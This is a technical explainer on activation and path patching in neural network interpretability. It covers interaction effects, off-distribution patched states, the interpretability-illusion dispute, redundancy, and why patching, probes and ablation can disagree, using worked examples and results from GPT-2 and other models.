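The two-layer network from the path patching example shows this. Its second layer, $f_1$, squares the sum of two signals, one that arrives through $f_0$ and one that goes around it. These signals are 2 and 1, respectively, on the reference input, and both are 0 on the counterfactual input. The table shows how much the output changes when a researcher switches these paths to the other input.

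| Starting run | Path through $f_0$ | Path around $f_0$ | Both paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 9 − 1 = 8 | 9 − 4 = 5 | 9 − 0 = 9 |
| Counterfactual | 4 − 0 = 4 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 9 − 0 = 9 |

The separate effects sum to 4 more than the joint effect in the first row and 4 less in the second. Squaring the sum of the two signals produces a cross term, 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, which requires both signals. Removing either path from the reference run eliminates this term, so both separate effects include it. Adding only one path to the counterfactual run does not create the term, so neither separate effect includes it.

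The paths a search keeps can therefore depend on which run it starts from. With a threshold of 4.5, a search that starts from the reference run would keep both paths, and one that starts from the counterfactual run would keep neither.

The effects add up to the total if a researcher switches the paths one after the other. Starting from the reference run, the effects are 8 and 1 if the path through $f_0$ goes first, and 4 and 5 if it goes second. Averaging over both orders gives 6 and 3, which sum to 9. This average, known in game theory as the Shapley value, splits the cross term equally by convention. The number of orders grows factorially with the number of paths, so ten paths have 3.6 million orders. Reporting the two effects from the counterfactual run together with the cross term (4, 1 and 4) keeps all the information.

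### Combinations that no input produces

When a researcher changes only the path through $f_0$ into $f_1$, $f_1$ reads $A = 1$ while the skip connection around $f_1$ still carries $A = 3$. No input to the network produces both values at once. The 1 is also a mixture, because $f_0$ contributes 0 and the skip connection around $f_0$ contributes 1, whereas $f_0$ normally contributes twice as much as that skip connection. In this network the mixture doesn't affect $f_1$, which reads only the sum and would receive the same 1 from an input of ⅓. In GPT-2 small the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a mixture is much less likely to match a state that an actual input produces.

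*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines when such mismatches matter. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The same can happen with almost any shape. Similarly, a patched component and its bypass each carry a natural value, but the two values may not occur together naturally.

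Grant and colleagues also measured three interventions in trained models: adding the average difference between two classes, rebuilding activations from sparse features, and patching along a trained direction. They did not test path patching, but in all three cases the altered activations differed from the natural distribution by more than natural samples differed from one another.

A divergence is harmless if later layers are unaffected by it, for example because they use only the sign of a number and only its size has changed. It can be misleading if it activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct such a case with three hidden units that each output 0 when their input is negative. The network outputs "A" if the sum of the three units' outputs is greater than 0.

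| Activation | Third unit's input | Total output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Class A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Class B, first case: (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | 0 | B |
| Class B, first case, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |

The patch adds the difference between the class averages. It produces the expected answer, but only through the third unit, which no natural input activates.

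Grant and colleagues then move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of the two class A activations. The network no longer answers A, and they take this to confirm that the divergence caused the change. However, that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of class A, and the network does not classify even this average as A. The same correction also removes the patch's effect in the second class B case, where the patch had worked through a unit that class A normally uses. So if an effect disappears after such a correction, that does not prove that a silent unit produced it.

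Some side effects appear only in certain contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives the answer A unless a separate context signal exceeds 0.75, in which case the answer is C. Without the patch, the signal never produces C when it is below 1. A researcher who tested only signals below 0.75 would see nothing wrong.

These constructed networks prove that the problem can occur but don't show how often it does. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) looked for it in Gemma 3. Patched activations had 0.91 to 1.10 times their original length and a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. Pairs of natural activations had length ratios of 0.90 to 1.11 and similarities of 0.997 to 1.000 in the middle 90% of cases. The lengths match well, but a similarity of 0.992 would count as above 0.99 and still fall below the natural range. Interventions at several token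 positions moved activations by similar amounts, but only those at one position changed the model's behaviour. This is better evidence against general disruption, which would probably have affected behaviour at the other positions too.

Software can also screen for unusual states. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for models that score responses, fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's natural activations. It then computes a patched activation's distance from the average, scaled by the natural variation in each direction:

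$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

$D$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation $a$ from the mean $\mu$, computed with covariance $\Sigma$. The library flags activations with $D > 2$ and labels them "pernicious" if the patch has at least 10% of the original effect. The threshold should depend on the number of dimensions, because a typical sample from a 64-dimensional Gaussian has a distance of about 8. The label also cannot separate real effects from spurious ones, since a real effect can be just as large.

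Grant and colleagues try to prevent divergence instead. When they train a direction to patch along, they penalise patched activations for differing from natural ones that have the intended values. On synthetic data, this reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy, and the directions transferred better to new classes. They caution that lower divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways. Path patching copies existing outputs without training anything, so researchers cannot add this penalty to it.

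A strange result doesn't prove a mismatch either. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) restored the clean outputs of attention heads in corrupted runs of a transformer that identifies top quarks. When restoring a head moves the score further from its clean value, they conclude that the head's output is incompatible with the rest of the run. But a head that opposes the clean answer would produce the same result.

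### Dormant pathways and the dispute over them

Patching along a trained direction carries a more specific risk. For example, a network might copy its input $x$ to its first and third hidden units and keep the second at 0. Its output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but never varies.

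Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, whose hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Replacing the third unit's value gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The second patch uses the variation in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit, and leaves the third unit, which normally carries the signal, unchanged.

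Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. In the IOI task, the MLP in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the position signal that the former send to the latter. They trained one direction in that MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8 to change this signal. They then removed the part of each direction that later computations cannot read.

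| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Predictions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Stream: trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Stream: same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

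The MLP direction loses most of its effect without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues call the MLP result an interpretability illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject that label. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers. They argue, among other things, that the correct direction also fails the test for illusions. In the three-unit network, this direction lies along the third unit, and when they remove its disconnected part, the output falls from 5 to 1.8. They add that rescaling the remaining part to length 1, as the original code does, would make the loss larger.

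The arithmetic shows the opposite.

| Part of the direction used | Third unit | First two units combined |
|---|---|---|
| Whole direction | 5 | 5 |
| Connected part, not rescaled | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Connected part, rescaled to length 1 | 5 | 5 |

Rescaling restores the full effect for both the correct direction and the one that uses the dormant unit, so the test cannot distinguish them in this network. This supports the reply's broader complaint. The test fails partly because the network has a single output, which makes the connected part of every direction point the same way. In GPT-2, whose MLP writes to 768 dimensions, the test did separate the two trained directions.

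Wu and colleagues also interpret the 4.2% rate of reversed predictions as a failure to find anything in the MLP. They are right that the direction gives little control over the answer. But the model's logit difference averaged about 3.3, so a patch can remove nearly half of it without reversing the prediction. That is a substantial effect, given that fully replacing the MLP changes almost nothing.

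Their criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair, so each direction may only produce one memorised answer. Makelov and colleagues themselves suspect the illusion is strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset.

Both groups accept that an intervention can work through a component that is inactive in normal runs. Wu and colleagues think this reveals the network's latent structure, whereas Makelov and colleagues think it is misleading about how the network normally solves the task. The second view is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to explain normal behaviour.

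Path patching doesn't train a direction, so it avoids searching for one that happens to work. But Makelov and colleagues recommend patching the residual stream because no earlier signal can bypass it. Path patching loses this protection when it sends different versions of the stream to different receivers.

### Sufficient sets that leave parts out

Suppose five components compute the same yes-or-no answer, and the output follows the majority. A researcher claims that only the first three matter. To test this, the researcher gives those three the reference input and the other two the counterfactual one. The three always outvote the two, so the output never changes and the claim gets a perfect score. The same claim about any of the ten possible sets of three would also get a perfect score.

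Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this limit of their score with a majority vote. When two sets have the same score, they prefer the smaller one by default. The resulting description is compact but doesn't show how much damage the network could withstand.

A completeness test corrupts the same components in the proposed circuit and in the whole network, then compares the results. If the researcher corrupts the first component, the whole network still has four correct votes out of five. The proposed circuit has only two, because the test also corrupts the components outside it. This difference shows that the proposed circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues used this kind of test on the IOI circuit, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets to corrupt, so nobody can try them all.

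The problem can arise without exact copies. Suppose three components contribute 3, 3 and 1 to a score that a sigmoid turns into a probability. The total of 7 gives 99.9%. If the smallest component switches to −1, the total of 5 still gives 99.3%, so a claim that omits that component looks nearly perfect. Measuring the score before the sigmoid would reveal the change of 2. This works when the saturation is at the output, but saturation inside the network can hide a component from every output metric.

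### Cancellation and the choice of prompts

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually score absolute changes to prevent cancellation across prompts, but they also describe a case where cancellation is useful. To find where a model stores facts about animals, a researcher could ask it which of two animals is bigger and add matching prompts that ask which is smaller. A preference for common words then helps on one version and hurts on the other, so its effect cancels in the average. Any other effect that changes sign between the two versions also cancels. Wang and colleagues' score for the IOI circuit also compares averages, so errors on individual prompts can cancel.

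Opposing paths cause the same problem within a single prompt. To address it, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) splits the 16,384 paths through one unit of an image network by the sign of their average contribution, then patches each group separately and all the paths together. This reveals large opposing effects even when their combined effect is small.

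The counterfactual prompts also determine which components seem to matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with sentences beginning "The organization estimates that 50-", with various numbers in place of 50. The model continued with a number after the hyphen 88.1% of the time. They then altered one head at a time, using either a noisy version of the prompt or a prompt with a different number.

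| Head | Numerical continuations, noisy prompt | Numerical continuations, different number |
|---|---|---|
| L5H6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| L6H1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that these heads help the model detect that the token before the hyphen is a number. Replacing it with another number leaves that information intact, so the heads seem irrelevant. This replacement is useful to a researcher studying how the model uses the number's value, as long as the conclusion is limited to that question.

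Small samples can also miss rare failures. If a claim fails on one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 200 prompts will miss the failure 82% of the time. Results also depend on how prompts are paired. Mazaheri patched 42 components in a task that tracks objects as they swap places, and repeated the experiment with four random assignments of donor prompts. The four runs found 21, 19, 15 and 23 statistically significant components, but only 14 were significant every time. Most of the unstable ones were single heads with tiny effects, while whole layers gave consistent results. Repeating an experiment with new pairs is therefore an easy way to check claims about individual heads.

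### More paths than anyone can test

In each layer of the two-layer induction model, a path can go through one of the eight heads or around them all, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 paths. Token positions increase this number sharply, because a head can read from its own position or any earlier one. For the token at position $t$, the number of paths from all input tokens is

$$1 + 16t + 32t(t+1)$$

The 1 counts the path that skips both layers. The second term counts paths through one head, with 16 heads and $t$ positions to read from. The third counts paths through two heads, with 64 pairs of heads and $t(t+1)/2$ ways to choose the positions. At the end of a 300-token text, the total is about 2.9 million, even without separating queries, keys and values.

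Each added layer multiplies the number of paths. At a million tests per second, testing the $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ paths of GPT-2 small would take about 3,000 years, even without counting positions. Testing each path alone would also not be enough, because path effects are not additive. The small model with 81 paths has 3,240 pairs of paths and about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ subsets.

In practice, researchers test groups of paths. In the number task, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ranked heads by their individual effects and added them to the claim in that order. Two heads of GPT-2 small recovered 72.8% of the behaviour, and eight recovered 98.0%. This method is fast, but it adds redundant heads late or not at all because each has little effect alone.

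The path contributions in some networks may also follow far fewer patterns than there are paths. In retina models with 256 path contributions per cell, *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* found that one pattern accounted for a median of 44% of the variation, and four patterns for 82%. Researchers don't know whether the paths of a language model are as regular, because nobody can list them all.

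### Sets that behave unlike their members

The effect of patching a set of components $C$ is the sum of the individual effects plus an interaction for every group within the set. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write this as

$$N(C) = \sum_{M \in C} N(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

where $N$ is the noising effect and $\mathrm{xINT}$ is the cross-interaction, extended from pairs to groups of any size. Individual scores give only the first sum.

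The gap between the joint effect of several heads and the sum of their separate effects can be large and of either sign. Gong and colleagues ablated the three name movers of GPT-2 small together with the eight backups, which changed the logit difference by 1.30, while the eleven separate effects add up to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was close to the sum. Heads that work in series show the opposite pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the nine heads that supply them with information about the repeated name. In all 36 pairs, each head had a smaller effect once the other was removed.

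Vaidyanathan and colleagues also compared the whole IOI circuit with the rest of the model, using 1,000 pairs of prompts.

| Heads replaced with corrupted values | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 heads outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The heads outside the circuit push the output toward the correct name while the circuit is intact, but toward the wrong name once it is ablated, so ablating them as well restores about 1.08.

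Ablating all 144 heads lowers the score by 3.68. The intact model averaged 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' data, so the remaining score is near zero, as expected when no head carries the original names to the last token. Ablating only the circuit leaves a score of roughly −1.2, which means the model prefers the wrong name. That preference comes from a mixed state in which 118 heads process the original sentence and 26 supply values from another.

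The comparison shows that the two groups of heads interact strongly, and that a circuit's ablation effect is not a share of the effect of ablating the whole model. It does not show that the 26 heads are the wrong circuit, or which of the other heads cause the reversal. The problem remains when edges are ablated instead of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shi and colleagues in which knocking out the IOI circuit's edges did more damage than knocking out the complete model.

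Mazaheri ran into a similar problem when he tried to restore a behaviour in Qwen3.6-27B from its parts. In the language task, he replaced all fourteen attention and MLP outputs in layers 36 to 42 with values from a donor prompt. The donor's answer then led the other wrong answers by an average of only 0.025, with an interval that includes zero. When he replaced the residual stream at layer 42 instead, the lead was 0.425.

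The two experiments differ because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. The stream after layer 42 is the stream entering layer 36 plus the fourteen outputs. If both patches cover the same tokens, the resulting streams differ only in the part that was there before layer 36, which still comes from the original prompt in the fourteen-output patch.

The fourteen outputs are therefore not sufficient without the donor's earlier stream. The earlier stream does not seem sufficient either, because replacing it at layer 33 had no detectable effect on the answer. The later layers may need both, as in an AND structure, or the donor's outputs may conflict with the original stream. Mazaheri warns that even the fourteen substituted outputs may be inconsistent with one another. The result does not show that the individual outputs are irrelevant, and Mazaheri did not use path patching to trace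 which of them the answer depends on.

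## When patching disagrees with probes or ablation

Researchers often check a patching result with a second method, such as a probe or ablation. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a variable from a network's activations. Ablation removes an activation instead of replacing it with its value from another input. Either method can disagree with patching even when every measurement is correct.

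### Readable variables with no effect

A linear probe predicts a variable from a weighted sum of the activations at a site. If it succeeds on new data, the site contains information about the variable, but later components may not use that information.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, found such a gap in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. The model planned research projects with a partner who wrote like a high-school student, a junior researcher, a researcher or a professor but never stated credentials. At the position just before the model's reply, a probe identified the partner's level with up to 79% accuracy at layer 8, but accuracy was close to the chance rate of 25% by layer 40. They then patched between conversations that differed only in one participant's level and measured the effect at the last layer. The patch had 1% of its full effect at layer 8 and 86%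 at layer 36.

Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the early representation is causally inert. But a patch just before the reply leaves the partner's messages unchanged, so later layers can recover the original expertise level from them. They also measure the effect by the confidence of a last-layer probe, which can barely recover the partner's level. A large value therefore shows that the final state resembles the other conversation's, but not that the model is using the partner's expertise level.

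At least four explanations are possible when a probe succeeds at a site but patching that site has no effect. The table lists observations that distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Task accuracy after the patch | Donor's value in later layers | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site is unused | Unchanged | Usually remains | Patch suspected copies too: including the site adds nothing |
| The bypass carries a copy | Unchanged | Remains at the site | Patch the copies too: including the site increases the effect |
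| A later read overwrites the patch | Unchanged | Disappears | Block the later read: the patch now works |
| The patch breaks the computation | Falls | May remain or disappear | Patch fewer positions or use a closer donor: accuracy recovers |

Measuring accuracy distinguishes a broken computation from overwriting, an unused site, and a copy. Checking later layers for the donor's value distinguishes overwriting from the other two, and the joint patch distinguishes an unused site from a copy. An unused value can also fade, so the disappearance of an early patch in Mazaheri's language task does not prove overwriting without the blocking test.

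Blocking attention can also reveal the route a model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could decode the nesting depth and the distance between brackets, but ablating the directions the probes found had almost no effect. When they stopped a closing position from attending to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 96.7 percentage points. Blocking attention to a random position lowered it by only 1.4 points.

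Patching the closing position recovered nothing before the second attention layer and everything after it, because the opening bracket's identity reaches that position only through attention. However, further interventions on queries and keys suggested that depth and distance may help direct that attention.

### Similar readouts with different effects

Mazaheri's experiments show that a probe can read a variable even when the task does not need it. Each passage appeared with several questions. One asked for the passage's language, while a control asked only whether the passage contained a question mark. A single linear map, fitted to all the tasks together, identified the language with 0.575 accuracy on the control prompts. The same procedure with shuffled labels reached 0.090.

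Ablation did separate the two tasks. Mazaheri replaced the residual stream at layer 39 with its average over other prompts of the same kind. Accuracy fell from 98% to 38% when the question asked for the language, but rose by 8 percentage points on the control task.

The size of a change in a readout also poorly predicts its effect on the answer. Mazaheri patched the residual stream, the attention output and a single attention head in layer 39 with values from a passage in another language. He used the lens to measure the donor language's rank on a logarithmic scale, where a rise of 1 is roughly a tenfold improvement. The three patches raised it by similar amounts, 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63.

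The effects of patching the stream, the attention output, and the head differed by up to 7.4-fold. The stream patch raised the donor's answer relative to the other wrong answers by 2.56, while the other two patches raised it by 0.44 and 0.35. The model switched to the donor's answer in 29 of 80 pairs with the stream patch, one with the attention output patch, and none with the head patch.

A likely reason is that the stream patch includes everything the donor run had accumulated by layer 39, while the other two patches let the original stream bypass the patched site. The readable direction still matters, because removing it from the patched stream eliminated 33–46% of the effect on the answer, whereas removing an equally large part of the activation along a random direction made almost no difference.

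### What patching and ablation each measure

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares patching with ablation in a model where components add independently to the score. Suppose a component contributes $\beta\,\alpha(x)$ on input $x$, where $\alpha$ is its activation and $\beta$ is the effect of one unit. If a researcher intervenes on a run with input $B$, using input $A$ as the donor, the score changes by

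$$\Delta_{\text{patch}} = \beta\,\big(\alpha(A) - \alpha(B)\big), \qquad \Delta_{\text{ablate}} = -\beta\,\alpha(B)$$

Patching therefore measures how much the activation differs between the two inputs, while ablation measures the activation's own size, so neither effect limits the size of the other. If $\beta = 1$ and the activation is 5 on both inputs, patching has no effect and ablation lowers the score by 5. If the activation is 5 on $A$ and 0 on $B$, patching raises the score by 5 and ablation has no effect.

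Khemais then constructs a case where every patch changes the answer and no single ablation does. The network has three components, each with $\beta = 1$ and an activation of 1 on $A$ and −½ on $B$. The score is the sum of their activations plus a constant ½, and the network answers "A" if the score is positive and "B" if negative.

| Intervention on the run with input $B$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
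| None | ½ − 3 × ½ = −1 | B |
| Patch one component from $A$ | ½ + 1 − 2 × ½ = ½ | A |
| Ablate one component | ½ − 2 × ½ = −½ | B |
| Ablate two components | ½ − ½ = 0 | Tie |
| Ablate all three components | ½ | A |

A researcher who only patched the components would think each one was decisive, while one who only ablated them individually would think each was dispensable. On the dose scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, the patch is a dose of −1 and the ablation is a dose of ⅓. Ablation moves the component only a third of the way from its value on $B$ to its value on $A$.

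Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, but the disagreement can occur with only one component. With one component and a constant of −½, the unpatched score is again −1, the patched score ½ and the ablated score −½. Redundancy matters in the run with input $A$, where the three components give a score of 3.5. Ablating one lowers the score to 2.5 and patching it from $B$ lowers it to 2, so neither changes the answer, though both would if there were only one component.

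Trained networks show similar gaps. In one of Khemais's small transformers, patching the output of the first layer's MLP changed the answer in 85% of cases, but ablating it left 57% of answers correct. The companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), tests Qwen2.5-1.5B on the IOI task with five pairs of names. The normalised effects of patching and ablating the same components differed by 0.22 to 0.85. Part of that gap may arise because Khemais patched the corrupted run but ablated the clean one, so the bypass differed as well as the intervention.

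*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) avoids this problem by applying both interventions to the same component in the same run. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", they replaced the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP at the last token with its value from "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The correct answer, "Yahoo", fell from 1st to 95th among the model's predictions. Over 500 pairs of factual prompts, the average squared change in the score was 2.31 times as large when they replaced the output as when they set it to zero (zero ablation). Zero ablation ranked this MLP only 9th of the model's 24 attention and MLP layers.

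The MLP's replacement effect was 0.214 when the donor had a different subject and a different relation (such as ownership or location). The effect fell to 0.081 when the donor shared the relation but only to 0.172 when it shared the subject. The MLP therefore mainly carries information about the relation, and giving the model the wrong relation does more harm than giving it none.

Self-repair can widen the gap further. Gong and colleagues found that removing GPT-2 small's name movers roughly tripled the backup heads' direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

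### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Researchers also combine the two methods by ablating the direction a probe uses to read a variable, to test whether the model needs that variable. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that the model may still need it even if performance hardly changes, because the ablation leaves the variable readable. A new probe trained on the ablated activations matched the original probe's accuracy of 1.000 in one model, and scored 0.988 in another, where the original had scored 0.987.

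Jiang explains this with an example in which two coordinates hold the same value, $h = (y, y)$. If the first probe reads only the first coordinate, ablating its direction gives $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. A model that also reads the first coordinate fails after the ablation, while one that reads the second is unaffected. Since $y$ is still present in both cases, the change in performance only shows which coordinate the model reads.

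A stronger test removes probe directions one at a time until no linear probe performs above chance, then deletes all of those directions in the running model. Jiang compares the resulting accuracy loss with the loss from deleting the same number of random directions. The table shows the loss as a share of the model's accuracy above chance. The parity task is to track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

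| Model and task | Directions deleted | Loss from probe directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, parity | About 96 of 128 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Small transformer, bracket depth | 32 of 128 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Pythia-160M, parity | Up to 256 of 768 | 0.71 | 0.024 |

Deleting a single probe direction on parity had reduced the small models' performance by less than 5%, so the earlier null results came from an incomplete ablation. The larger deletion was often incomplete too, and it removes only what a linear probe can read. In one small model, deleting 23 directions reduced the probe to chance, but the model still solved the task. The model may not have needed the variable at that layer, or may have stored it in a nonlinear form.

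A full patch replaces every copy of the information within the site, while deleting one direction can leave other copies in place. In a fine-tuned version of Mamba-130M, which is not a transformer but also has a residual stream, patching layer 22 recovered 97.5% of the lost score on parity, but deleting one direction there had almost no effect.

The way researchers fit a probe can also make its results disagree with patching. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ordinary least-squares probes with ridge probes, which penalise large weights. The least-squares probes predicted the variable accurately, but interventions along their directions failed. The ridge directions closely matched those found by a method that directly optimises the intervention's effect.

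For example, suppose a site holds $(y + n, n)$, where $n$ is a small amount of noise, and the model reads only the first coordinate. A least-squares probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first and recovers $y$ exactly. A patch along the probe's direction splits the change in $y$ between the two coordinates, so the model receives only half of it. A ridge probe can instead put most of its weight on the first coordinate, which leaves a small error in its estimate of $y$.

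Other probe directions may have no role in the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that ablating features used only by the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, while ablating features used by both the probe and the model changed many more answers. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes, ablating probe directions had either weak effects or no more effect than random controls. Neither result alone proves that a model doesn't need the variable, since a refitted probe might still find it.

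### Controls and what they exclude

A patch that changes the answer needs controls as much as one that does nothing.

| Control | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| Matched donors that differ only in the variable | Other differences between the prompts caused the effect |
| Shuffled donors with the same variable but different tokens | The patch only copied particular tokens |
| Random heads | Patching any heads would have the same effect |
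| Task accuracy beside every flip rate | The patch broke the computation and produced the donor's answer by chance |
| Repeated donor pairings | The result depends on one assignment of donors |

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used the first three controls. Gemma 2-2B had to complete three-token patterns in which the last token repeats either the first or the second. Without examples, it completed the first kind of pattern correctly only 1% of the time. Patching 16 heads from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 56%, while patching random heads outside the circuit gave less than 1%.

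Donors for the two rules ended with the same tokens, and the choice of donor determined which token the model repeated. Wessel also shuffled the donors' tokens while keeping the rule, and patched only the heads thought to carry the rule. In Gemma, shuffled donors preserved 73% of the matched donors' effect for the first rule, so some of the effect depended on particular tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, matched and shuffled donors worked almost equally well.

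A flip rate, the share of cases in which the model switches to the donor's predicted answer, is misleading without a suitable baseline. In Mazaheri's language task, a model that chose randomly among the four letters would pick the donor's letter 25% of the time. A clean run rarely picks that letter, so using it as the baseline would make a destructive patch look successful. That comparison produced six false positives in one of Mazaheri's runs.

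Subtracting the average rate of the other wrong letters removes most of this bias, but it is still necessary to check accuracy. With patches at layer 48 and above, the model still favoured the donor's letter, but its accuracy fell from 92% to about 20%. Mazaheri does not treat these results as evidence that the patch transferred the language, because a patch this late replaces most of the computation at once.

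Changing the donor pairing can change the list of important components even when the prompts stay the same. In Mazaheri's object-tracking task, only 14 components were significant under all four pairings. A single pairing would have given a list 7–64% longer, even after correcting for multiple comparisons within that pairing.
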